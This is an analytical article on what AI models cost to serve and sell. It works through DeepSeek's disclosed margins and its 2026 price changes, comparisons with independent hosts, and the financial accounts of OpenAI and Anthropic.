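The scores represent only two or three puzzles out of 120, so the last column is very rough. Raising the effort setting by one step doubled the cost per task for o3 and more than quadrupled it for o4-mini. A cost figure given without the effort setting could easily be wrong by that much. On tasks that o3 could solve at medium effort, high effort used more tokens to reach the same answers.

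The high-effort tests also show how missing results can distort a comparison. At that setting, o3 returned answers to 37 of the 100 puzzles in the original ARC-AGI set, and 82% of those answers were right. Counting the missing answers as wrong would lower the score to 30%. The answered puzzles were probably the easier ones, so their average cost would be lower than the average for all 100. ARC Prize left these results off its leaderboard.

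Cost per task also depends on the software around the model. An evaluator decides which tools the model can use, what instructions it receives and when to stop it. CAISI limited each attempt at its cybersecurity tasks to a million tokens, weighted by type, and each attempt at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, to half that. It says its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its instructions, software and token limits. A tight limit reduces spending on failed attempts, but it also reduces the number of tasks solved by cutting off some attempts that would have succeeded.

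Token counts for the same text also vary between developers, because each has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If one tokenizer splits a document into 1,000 tokens and another splits it into 1,250, reading the document costs 25% more with the second at the same list price. The difference can be larger for computer code or for languages other than English. Cost per task includes this effect as long as the evaluator uses each developer's own token counts.

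The choice of benchmarks determines which models count as equally capable. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On CAISI's benchmarks, some of which are not public, it was closer to GPT-5, an older model. A buyer who trusts DeepSeek's benchmarks would compare V4 Pro's cost with that of GPT-5.4 instead of GPT-5.4 mini, and would probably find a much bigger saving. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes its selection more trustworthy. Still, a buyer whose work resembles DeepSeek's benchmarks might reasonably prefer the comparison with GPT-5.4.

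## DeepSeek's prices and what they show about serving costs

CAISI's comparisons measured prices, not what DeepSeek spends to serve its models. DeepSeek published its own figures for one day's serving costs in early 2025. Its prices have since risen and fallen sharply. In August 2026 it raised the price of V4-Flash as much as fivefold, 17 days after the model's official release. The old price probably already covered the cost of serving, so DeepSeek probably had some other reason for the increase.

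### The 545% "theoretical" margin

DeepSeek published an overview of the system that served V3 and R1 on 1 March 2025, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. The figures cover 24 hours at the end of February. On average, 226.75 servers were in use, each with eight H800s, and DeepSeek priced them at $2 per GPU-hour, as it had for training:

226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072

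The company then calculated what it would have earned if it had charged R1's prices for every token. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* lists those prices, and multiplying them by the day's traffic gives the same result.

| Tokens | Amount | R1's price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,900 |
| New input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
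| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,900 |
| Total | 776 billion | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek's own total is $562,027, and the small difference comes from rounding the token counts. Subtracting the cost leaves $474,955, which is 545% of the cost. Pandaily calls the 545% a "profit margin", but a margin is a share of revenue and can't exceed 100%. The gross margin is about 85%.

The number of servers also fits the speeds DeepSeek gave. A server processed about 73,700 input tokens per second or generated about 14,800 output tokens per second. At those rates, the day's input needed 95 servers and its output 131, for a total of 226, which is almost exactly the reported average. As with the GPU-hours for V3, the figures are consistent with each other, but all of them come from DeepSeek.

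The 85% margin is not very sensitive to the assumed cost of the chips. At $3.60 per GPU-hour, SemiAnalysis' average for H100s at the time, it would have been 72%. DeepSeek also counted the cost of only the servers in use, which is fair if the rest had other work to do. If it had needed to pay for its peak of 278 servers all day, the margin would have been 81%.

The revenue figure is much more doubtful, as DeepSeek acknowledged. It said it earned less because V3 was much cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and customers got a discount at night. If customers had paid for half the tokens, at half of R1's prices on average, the margin would have been 38%.

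Later reports suggest that the shortfall was far larger. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* puts revenue for the first seven months of 2026 at 475 million yuan ($70.7 million), roughly ten times the total for 2025, which was therefore about $7 million. If every day of a year had matched the one DeepSeek described, it would have earned $205 million in theory and spent $32 million on serving. Actual revenue was only about 3% of the theoretical amount and might not have covered the cost of the chips, though traffic may well have fallen after February, when R1 was still new.

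The disclosure is better evidence about costs than about profits. A server that costs $16 an hour and generates 14,800 tokens per second produces a million output tokens for 30 cents. The server in the invented example at the start generated 5,000 per second, so a million cost 89 cents.

DeepSeek reached this speed partly by serving many users at once. To generate a token, a chip has to read an expert's parameters from memory, which can take longer than the calculation itself. If tokens from many users need the same expert at once, the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. In V3, each token goes to only 8 of 256 experts, so the average expert receives one token in 32, and in a small service few tokens share each reading. DeepSeek spread the experts over many servers, so that each chip held only a few and received tokens from many users.

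### V4-Flash at three cents a task

DeepSeek released a preview of V4-Flash in April 2026 and the official version on 31 July. Both have 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and differ only in their post-training, according to *DeepSeek V4 Flash低价斩杀线背后*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体. DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million tokens for new input, $0.0028 for cached input and $0.28 for output.

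A few days later, Artificial Analysis estimated what customers would pay per task on its benchmarks. It also scores models out of 100 on an index that combines nine tests of coding, reasoning and office work. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) gives the results.

| Model | Average cost per task | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | $0.03 | 50 |
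| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | $0.86 | 57 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.86 | 59 or more |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | $3.15 | 59 or more |

Fable 5 cost 105 times as much per task as V4-Flash. V4-Flash's 3-cent cost is rounded, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 90 to 126. Fable 5's output price is almost 180 times V4-Flash's. The difference in cost per task may be smaller than this because V4-Flash generated more tokens, or because the two models' input prices are closer.

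Fable 5 scored at least nine points higher than V4-Flash, and V4-Flash may not be usable for tasks that need that extra ability. The table therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek could do Fable 5's work for a hundredth of the price. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash is a fairer comparison because it also scored 50. AsiaOne also calls V4-Flash the cheapest model "to run", but the costs are what customers pay, not what DeepSeek spends to run it.

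### The August price rise

On 6 August, DeepSeek told its API customers (those who use its models through their own software) that it would soon raise all its API prices sharply. It advised them to plan their usage and limit how much they prepaid. It announced the new prices on 13 August, and they took effect at midnight Beijing time on 17 August.

The new prices are twice as high during peak hours, which DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC from Monday to Friday. These are morning and afternoon office hours in China. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) had reported at the start of July that the company would double its rates at peak hours.

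| V4-Flash, per million tokens | 31 July | From 17 August, off-peak | From 17 August, peak | Increase at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $0.0028 | $0.007 | $0.014 | 5.0-fold |
| New input | $0.14 | $0.22 | $0.44 | 3.1-fold |
| Output | $0.28 | $0.66 | $1.32 | 4.7-fold |

Press reports emphasised the peak prices. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reported that rates would rise more than fourfold, which is true of output at peak hours. But peak hours cover only 35 of the 168 hours in a week. A customer with steady traffic around the clock would pay an average of $0.80 per million output tokens, 2.8 times the old price. An American company that uses the model only during its working day would pay 2.4 times the old price.

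The largest increases were for cached input, which matters most to customers running agents. *DeepSeek宣布API涨价，8月17日起峰值价格最高涨至27元，新版V4 Pro正式上线* (张) describes the rise for cached input as relatively small. But by its own figures, the peak-hour price of cached input for V4 Pro, DeepSeek's larger model, rose twelvefold, from 0.025 to 0.30 yuan, while the price of output rose 4.5-fold.

Artificial Analysis' 3-cent figure was therefore out of date two weeks after publication. At the new prices, the same tokens would have cost 5 to 8 cents off-peak and 9 to 15 cents at peak, depending on how much of the bill was for cached input. Fable 5 would still have cost at least 21 times as much.

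DeepSeek had cut V4 Pro's prices sharply before it raised them in August. When CAISI tested the model in April, DeepSeek was charging $3.48 per million output tokens. By the summer, it had cut the prices of new input, cached input and output to exactly a quarter of their April levels, which took output to $0.87. From 17 August, it charged $1.98 for output off-peak and $3.96 at peak. Compared with April, output was 43% cheaper off-peak and 14% more expensive at peak, while new input was cheaper and cached input more expensive at all hours.

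DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, seems to have explained the earlier cut at a meeting with investors in May. 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026) reports him saying that the company priced one model high because it feared too much demand, and later cut the price to a quarter of that. He didn't name the model in that remark, but V4 Pro fits.

### V4.1-Flash, a larger model at a lower price

DeepSeek replaced V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash on 10 September and lowered its prices again. Off-peak, a million tokens cost $0.15 for new input, $0.60 for output and $0.003 for cached input, and all three prices double at peak hours. Even off-peak, new and cached input cost 7% more than they did for V4-Flash in July, and output costs more than twice as much.

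This is a different product, so the change is not simply a reversal of the August rise. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as V4-Flash, and the downloadable file is three times as large. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), published by a company that hosts open models, reports that Artificial Analysis gave it 40 points, compared with 35 for V4-Flash. (V4-Flash's earlier score of 50 came from another version of the index.)

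A larger model can be cheaper to serve, because much of the cost depends on the number of active parameters. V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion active parameters to read input and 16 billion to write output, while V4-Flash used 13 billion for both. V4.1-Flash also stores about a quarter as much data as V4-Flash for each token it has already read.

| Compared with V4-Flash | Change in the work per token | Change in price since August |
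|---|---|---|
| New input | 38% fewer active parameters | 32% lower |
| Output | 23% more active parameters | 9% lower |
| Cached input | about 75% less stored data | 57% lower |

DeepSeek cut prices most where the new design saves the most. This suggests that its relative prices at least roughly follow its costs, but it gives little evidence about the size of its margins.

The low price of cached input makes a large difference to the cost of running agents. Writing in VentureBeat, Franzen (2026) gives the example of an agent that rereads the same 500,000 tokens 100 times. The rereading would cost 15 cents on V4.1-Flash off-peak, $15 on Kimi K3 and $25 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. These amounts leave out new input and output, so the gap between total bills would usually be smaller.

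In October, DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash without changing its list price. DeepSeek says the new version scores higher on coding tasks and writes shorter outputs, so the cost per task probably fell. V4.1-Flash's list prices for new input and output were never the lowest on the market. When it launched, Franzen listed lower prices for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 Flash, at $0.10 for input and $0.30 for output. Later in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna also had lower input and output prices than V4.1-Flash.

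### Whether the July price covered the cost of serving

The 2025 disclosure allows a rough estimate of what V4-Flash cost to serve. Output from V3 or R1 cost 30 cents per million tokens, and new input cost about 14 cents if cached tokens cost nothing. V3 and R1 have 37 billion active parameters, while V4-Flash has 13 billion. If the cost per token is proportional to active parameters, V4-Flash's output would cost 11 cents per million tokens and its new input 5 cents. At the July prices of 28 and 14 cents, DeepSeek would have had a gross margin of 62% on output and 65% on new input.

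This estimate assumes the same chips, the same $2 rent and equally busy servers. If each GPU-hour cost $4, the margins would fall to 25% and 31%. The estimate also ignores attention, which takes more computation on the long texts that agents process. But DeepSeek would lose money on each token it sold only if its costs were well over twice the estimate.

Reports of DeepSeek's accounts support the same conclusion. In July, people familiar with the company said that its gross margin on API access to V4 was above 50% and attributed this to serving more requests with fewer chips (张, *报道：DeepSeek开始筹备上市，年度经常性收入达4亿至5亿美元*). Figures reported in August for January to July put the gross margin at 82.9% on API sales and 44.6% for the whole company (张, *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*). Both reports cover the period before the price rise.

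The gap between the 82.9% API margin and the 44.6% company-wide margin probably comes mostly from the cost of serving people who use DeepSeek's website and app for free. The company's total cost of revenue was about 263 million yuan. If nearly all its revenue came from the API, serving API customers cost about 81 million yuan, and everything else cost about 182 million yuan ($27 million). The 44.6% figure is therefore the one to compare with other developers' company-wide margins.

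These numbers come from anonymous sources, the weakest grade of evidence, and they are hard to reconcile. According to the July report, annual recurring revenue (a recent month's subscription or usage income multiplied by twelve) was $400 million to $500 million. That is $33 million to $42 million a month, so one month at that rate would bring in roughly half of the $70.7 million that DeepSeek reportedly earned in seven months. Both figures could be right if sales grew very quickly after V4's release.

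The margins also depend on how DeepSeek divides its chips between products and research. From January to July, it spent about 11 billion yuan renting servers and buying equipment, 42 times its total cost of revenue. If it assigned a little more of that spending to the API, the reported margin would be much lower.

The third piece of evidence is Liang's statement to investors that DeepSeek prices its API to recover the cost of newly bought equipment in ten months. The statement comes from a leaked transcript. Two reporters at a Chinese business daily, 李 and 温 (2026), write in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the content. But 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) warns that speech-recognition software produced the text, an AI tidied it up, and the numbers may contain errors.

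Liang also described this price as a sixfold profit. That is consistent with a server earning back its purchase price in ten months if the equipment lasts five years, because it would then earn six times that price. Hardware would take up a sixth of revenue. The next table gives the gross margin for shorter equipment lives, before electricity and other running costs.

| Life of the equipment | Revenue as a multiple of purchase price | Gross margin |
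|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.4 | 58% |
| 3 years | 3.6 | 72% |
| 4 years | 4.8 | 79% |
| 5 years | 6.0 | 83% |

The margins in the table range from a little over 50%, the lower bound in the July report, to 82.9%, the figure in the August report. The higher margins assume that a server earns as much in its fifth year as in its first, which is doubtful when token prices are falling. If revenue halved each year, the margin would fall to 57%, but a server would still earn 2.3 times its purchase price over five years.

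None of the three pieces of evidence is strong by itself, and Liang and the anonymous sources had an incentive to impress investors. But the three rest on different information, and all place DeepSeek's API prices well above its serving costs. Efficiency therefore explains the low July price better than a subsidy on each token does.

### What an independent host's price can prove

V4-Flash is open-weight, so other companies also serve it, and their prices offer another way to check DeepSeek's costs. Doubleword, which mainly runs large jobs that customers don't need immediately, published three sets of prices. Its *DeepSeek V4-Flash 0731* lists them, except for the cached-input rates, which are in its *DeepSeek V4 Flash*.

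| Per million tokens | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubleword, immediate | $0.09 | $0.02 | $0.18 |
| Doubleword, delayed | $0.07 | $0.01 | $0.14 |
| Doubleword, within 24 hours | $0.05 | $0.01 | $0.09 |
| DeepSeek, 31 July | $0.14 | $0.0028 | $0.28 |
| DeepSeek, off-peak from 17 August | $0.22 | $0.007 | $0.66 |
| Yotta Labs, all hours | $0.33 | no separate rate | $0.99 |

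If a host covers its costs at a given price, serving the model costs that host no more than the price. So if Doubleword covers its costs at 18 cents, an efficient operator can serve V4-Flash's output for less than even DeepSeek's July price. This suggests that DeepSeek's July price was not below the cost of serving the model. A host's price is especially useful for estimating serving costs because the host downloaded the model for free and doesn't have to pay for research or training.

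But outsiders don't know whether Doubleword covers its costs. A host may sell at a loss to attract customers, or use chips that would otherwise stand idle. The 24-hour price is weak evidence because Doubleword can run those jobs whenever it has spare capacity. Doubleword also limits how much immediate service it offers, so it may not be able to serve many customers at 18 cents.

The cost of serving a model can depend heavily on the hardware. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* compares the cost of serving R1 on two systems at the same speed for each user. A million tokens cost 8 cents on Nvidia's GB300 system and 89 cents on AMD's MI325X, about eleven times as much. A host with newer chips could therefore undercut DeepSeek even if DeepSeek's software were much more efficient, and a host with older chips could lose money at DeepSeek's price even if DeepSeek were not subsidising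 that price.

A high price from a host proves even less about serving costs. Yotta Labs charges $0.33 for input and $0.99 for output, exactly halfway between DeepSeek's off-peak and peak prices. Its prices for V4 Pro are also exactly halfway. Yotta seems to have based its prices on DeepSeek's, so they are not independent evidence.

Liang told investors that DeepSeek's ten-month rule left no profit for independent hosts, because they couldn't match its costs. He said that if DeepSeek aimed for a hundredfold profit, a host with costs twenty times as high could still undercut it. Doubleword's prices suggest that he was too confident, though this depends on the type of work. An agent task that reads a million tokens, 90% of them cached, and writes 20,000 would have cost 2.2 cents at DeepSeek's July prices and 3.1 cents at Doubleword's immediate rates. After the August rise, DeepSeek would charge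 4.2 cents off-peak and 8.3 cents at peak, which leaves hosts much more room for profit.

V4.1-Flash may reduce this competition. V4-Flash fits on two H200s, but Yotta Labs estimates that V4.1-Flash needs a server with eight GPUs in practice. A host with little traffic would find it harder to keep such a server busy. Yotta itself did not offer the model as of mid-October.

### Why DeepSeek raised its prices

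Rai reports that DeepSeek's stated reason was "to allocate resources more reasonably". The company is short of chips. In the transcript published by 虎嗅网, Liang puts its computing power at the equivalent of about 20,000 Hopper chips, roughly a tenth of what the leading American developers have. He also says production capacity is the main obstacle to replacing Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones.

Demand rose sharply after the official release of V4-Flash. 钛媒体 reports that users of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, processed 7.1 trillion tokens with it in one week, and argues that requests at busy times overwhelmed DeepSeek's servers. OpenRouter's traffic can't have done this alone. If V4-Flash needs computing power in proportion to its active parameters, about 800 H800s could have handled that traffic, about a trillion tokens a day, in 2025. DeepSeek's direct customers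 and free users add an unknown amount to the load, and the company also needs chips for research.

A shortage explains the peak prices well, because doubling the price during Chinese office hours gives customers a reason to move work to the night, when more servers are available. The shortage explains the off-peak rise less well, although chips that serve customers at night can't be used to train new models at the same time.

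Liang's remarks about demand weaken it further. He told investors in May that doubling the price would hardly change how many tokens customers used, because everyone could already afford them. If he was right, a general price rise would do little to relieve busy servers but would bring in a lot of money. He added that DeepSeek could charge more if it wanted to maximise profit. However, customers may react more strongly to a fivefold increase than to a doubling.

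DeepSeek's need for revenue had grown by August. It had raised more than 50 billion yuan in its first funding round, including 20 billion from Liang and 10 billion from Tencent, according to 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*. It was seeking another 50 billion and preparing to list its shares. Rai notes that Liang would have to consider investors' expectations for the first time. By September, DeepSeek's annualized revenue had reached $1 billion, up from less than $500 million a few months earlier. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* attributes the increase partly to the price rise. Even the off-peak price of output had risen 2.4-fold, so revenue could have doubled without any growth in usage.

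Introductory pricing is a less convincing explanation. DeepSeek had charged the same for new input and output since the preview in April, so it did not set a special price for the official launch of V4-Flash. It had also announced peak pricing a month before the launch, and there is no direct evidence that it planned the larger rise in advance. The official version was on sale at the low price for only 17 days, while the comparison with Fable 5 was bringing the company a great deal of attention, but an unexpected surge in demand would have produced the same sequence of events.

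Investors' money explains how DeepSeek paid for its chips, research and free app better than it explains the price of V4-Flash. From January to July, the company's revenue was less than a twentieth of what it spent on computing infrastructure. In May, Liang reportedly told investors that revenue of $1 billion a year would cover all of DeepSeek's expenses. The company reached that rate in September, but by then it had been spending on infrastructure at a rate of about $2.8 billion a year.

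## The accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have audited accounts, whereas most of the evidence about DeepSeek's finances came from anonymous reports and a leaked transcript. The main figures from OpenAI's accounts leaked in June 2026, and Anthropic included its own in the prospectus it filed in October to sell shares to the public. On average, customers of both companies pay more than it costs to serve them. However, OpenAI spends more on research than it receives in revenue, while Anthropic came close to breaking even in the first nine months of 2026.

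The accounts are good evidence for company totals but contain little about individual models. Outside estimates put the cost of GPT-4's final training run at $40 million to $78 million, which would be 1% or less of OpenAI's research spending in 2024. OpenAI's leaked figures also don't show spending on safety work separately.

### OpenAI's leaked figures

*OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives the main lines of OpenAI's accounts for 2024 and 2025. Zitron writes that he saw audited documents and that the Financial Times independently verified them. This makes the figures more reliable than most leaks, but readers can't see the notes that define each line. The figures for early 2026 come from documents OpenAI gave its shareholders. The Information reported them, and *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026) relayed them in Chinese.

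| $ billions | 2024 | 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 5.7 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 3.5 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 8.6 |
| Sales, marketing and administration | 2.02 | 7.30 | 2.9 (calculated) |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | 9.3 |
| Gross margin | 28% | 43% | 39% |
| Margin after research and development | −183% | −104% | −112% |

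For every dollar of revenue in 2025, OpenAI spent 57 cents on cost of revenue and $1.47 on research and development. Its gross margin was therefore 43%, but subtracting research and development as well leaves a loss slightly larger than its revenue.

Even if OpenAI had stopped developing new models and spent nothing on research, it would still have lost about $1.0 billion in 2024, $1.7 billion in 2025 and $0.7 billion in early 2026. Sales and marketing cost $5.73 billion in 2025, five times as much as the year before. A company that had stopped growing could cut much of that spending, though it might also lose customers to rivals with newer models.

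龙 takes the 39% margin in early 2026, up from 33% a year earlier, as a sign that the cost of serving was falling. But the full-year accounts put the 2025 margin at 43%. If it was 33% in the first quarter, it must have averaged about 44% in the other three, so it fell at the start of 2026, unless the two documents define cost of revenue differently. Either way, a gross margin can't show whether serving became cheaper, because it also changes with prices and the number of free users.

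### Where the cost of free users appears

More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, and most of them pay nothing. A company can record the cost of serving free users under cost of revenue, as part of delivering its product, or under sales and marketing, as a way of attracting customers. The second choice gives a higher gross margin for the same business.

The leaked figures don't show which choice OpenAI made. 龙 describes cost of revenue as mainly the cost of running models, without separating paying users from free ones. Zitron reports that Microsoft, OpenAI's main cloud supplier, charged it $17.2 billion for 2025, of which $10.59 billion was for research and development, $6.05 billion for cost of revenue and $527 million for sales and marketing. The $527 million may be for computing that served free users, but it could also be for something else, such as joint marketing.

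The possible error has limits, which the next table shows by moving costs into cost of revenue.

| Treatment of 2025 costs | Gross margin |
|---|---|
| As reported | 43% |
| Adding Microsoft's charge for sales and marketing | 39% |
| Adding all sales and marketing | −1% |

The last row is far too pessimistic, since the sales and marketing line must also include salespeople and advertising. Even on that assumption, revenue would almost have covered the cost of serving everyone. If cost of revenue already includes the cost of serving all free users, the margin on paying customers is higher than 43%. For example, if a third of the $7.5 billion went on free users, that margin would be 62%.

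### How much of the research was training

Zitron thinks the $10.59 billion that Microsoft charged for research was most likely the cost of training OpenAI's models. That is true only if "training" includes experiments and models that OpenAI never released. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, including only about $500 million on the final training runs of released models.

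The accounts are compatible with that estimate. They show $7.81 billion in research and development costs for 2024, so $5 billion for computing would leave $2.8 billion for staff and everything else. The final runs would be 6% of research and development costs and 4% of the company's total costs. The accounts don't divide research computing between experiments and final runs, so they can't be used to check that split.

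If a tenth of Microsoft's research charge for 2025 also went to final runs, those runs cost about $1.1 billion. This is only an extrapolation, and the share could easily have changed as OpenAI did more reinforcement learning. A journalist could therefore put the cost of "training" in 2025 at $19 billion, $10.6 billion or $1.1 billion.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October, contains the company's first public accounts. An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter figures. The annual accounts are audited, but the figures for 2026 are not (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The unaudited figures are still stronger evidence than leaked ones.

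The SEC does not vouch for the figures, and the prospectus may still change. Figures that circulated before the amendment were less reliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cited a Bloomberg report of $16.8 billion in third-quarter revenue and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. The amendment gave almost the same revenue but a margin of 15%.

Anthropic reports an expense called compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, gives the totals for the third quarter and the first nine months of 2026. The table's figures for the first two quarters combine these totals with other published figures.

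| $ billions, 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 | 33.24 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.86 | 18.81 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 | $1.77 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.67 | +0.97 | −0.57 | −1.26 |

The third row is a measure Anthropic calls "compute efficiency", according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The name is a little misleading, because the ratio rises when Anthropic gets more work out of each chip, but also when it raises prices, fills idle servers or spends less on research. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the ratio was about 40 cents in early 2025 and that the costs include training new models as well as serving customers.

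Over the nine months, Anthropic had 43% of its revenue left after paying for all its computing. Sacra warns that this is not a gross margin, because it also subtracts the computing used for research. OpenAI's gross margin for 2025 was also 43%, but that figure does not subtract computing used for research.

### What the 85% margin refers to

The day after the filing, The Information published a much higher figure in a newsletter by Palazzolo, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The 85% is probably Anthropic's gross margin for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports revenue of $16.28 billion for that period and a cost of revenue for serving customers of $2.4 billion, which leaves 85% of revenue.

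The accounts therefore separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of research, even though the compute and infrastructure expense combines them. That expense was $8.9 billion in the first half of the year. If the whole cost of revenue was for computing, $6.5 billion, or 73%, of the computing expense went to other purposes. Most of that must have gone to training and experiments. The rest may include serving free users, as it may at OpenAI, and running Claude for Anthropic's own researchers.

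Kahn also writes that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the same six months. That can't be right if all computing cost $8.9 billion. The $9.7 billion is more likely total research and development spending, including salaries.

Before the filing became public, PitchBook (2026), another investment research firm, used data on Anthropic's computing to estimate a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. The filing shows that 52% of that quarter's revenue remained after all computing costs, including research. PitchBook's estimate is much closer to 52% than to 85%, so the firm probably counted a lot of research computing as a cost of serving.

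Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year while its cost of revenue grew 135%, which implies that its gross margin rose from only about 12% to 85%. Higher sales of expensive models, busier servers and better software could all have contributed, as could a change in how Anthropic divides its computing between customers and research. The 85% covers only the first half of the year, before Anthropic's computing became more expensive.

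The 85% and 43% figures cover different periods, and the two companies record some of their revenue differently. OpenAI also has far more free users, and the companies may put the cost of serving free users on different lines of their accounts. The figures therefore don't show that Anthropic spends a quarter as much as OpenAI per dollar of revenue to serve its customers.

### Cloud sales booked gross or net

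Many customers buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keep part of the payment. Anthropic records the full payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense. If a customer pays $100, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue, as *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (Axios, 2026) illustrates. This is called gross reporting, and *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) confirms that Anthropic's prospectus uses it. OpenAI uses net reporting for certain sales through partners such as Microsoft, recording only its own share as revenue.

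Suppose the cloud company keeps $20 of the $100 and the answers cost $15 to produce. The developer has $65 left whichever method it uses, but its gross margin depends on where it records the $20 in its accounts.

| Treatment of the $20 | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross, as a sales expense | $100 | $15 | 85% |
| Gross, as a cost of revenue | $100 | $35 | 65% |
| Net, deducted from revenue | $80 | $15 | 81% |

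*Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the three cloud companies. Anthropic does not disclose how much each of them keeps. If they kept 20% of that 40%, and Anthropic counted their share as a sales expense, moving that share to cost of revenue would lower the margin for the first half of the year from 85% to 77%.

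Gross reporting also accounts for some of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, but not all of it. In September 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was on course to exceed $65 billion and OpenAI's $40 billion. Under the same assumptions, net reporting would lower Anthropic's figure to about $60 billion. It would close the gap only if the cloud companies kept 96% of what their customers paid for Claude.

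### The third quarter's short-term compute

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. The amendment attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares.

The short-term computing made up just over half of the quarter's bill. Anthropic says it "costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts but gives no percentage. If the short-term price was 50% higher, the same computing would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, and Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $1.1 billion instead of a loss. If the price was twice as high, the profit would have been $1.9 billion. So the same amount of work on the same kind of chip can produce a profit or a loss,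 depending on when the company signed the contract.

Anthropic usually contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so most of its costs are fixed long before it knows how much it will sell. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline, which has to pay for its aircraft whether or not the seats are full. In the second quarter, computing costs rose 64% and revenue rose 144%. In the third quarter, computing costs rose 77% and revenue rose 47%.

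Price cuts had a smaller effect. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by $6.0 billion instead of $5.4 billion.

Anthropic also publishes an adjusted margin, which leaves out the donation charge and employees' pay in shares. It fell from 19% to 15%. The adjustment removes about $3.1 billion of third-quarter costs, including about $1.1 billion of pay in shares. Leaving out the donation charge is reasonable for judging what the business costs to run, but leaving out pay in shares is harder to defend, because Anthropic would otherwise have to pay its staff more cash.

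### Buying, leasing and depreciation

Until recently, Anthropic mostly bought computing as a service from cloud companies and recorded the cost as the capacity became available. It now also leases equipment directly. Strauss and O'Reilly cite $161 billion in five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom and write that Anthropic will account for them much like investments in equipment.

The way a contract is classified can change the reported profit even if the payments stay the same. Suppose a company pays $10 billion a year for five years. Under a cloud contract, it records $10 billion of operating expenses each year. If the contract is instead a finance lease under American accounting rules, the company accounts for it as if it had borrowed money to acquire the equipment. At 8% interest, the payments are worth $39.9 billion at the start. The company spreads that amount over the five years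 and records interest separately.

| $ billions | Cloud service, each year | Finance lease, year 1 | Finance lease, year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating expense | 10.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Interest, outside operating profit | 0 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Total charged against profit | 10.0 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| Payments counted in operating cash flow | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.7 |

The lease raises operating profit by $2 billion every year, although total profit is lower in the early years. Operating cash flow improves even more, because most of each payment counts as repaying a debt. The company pays $50 billion over five years in both cases. Anyone comparing Anthropic's margins before and after the change must allow for this.

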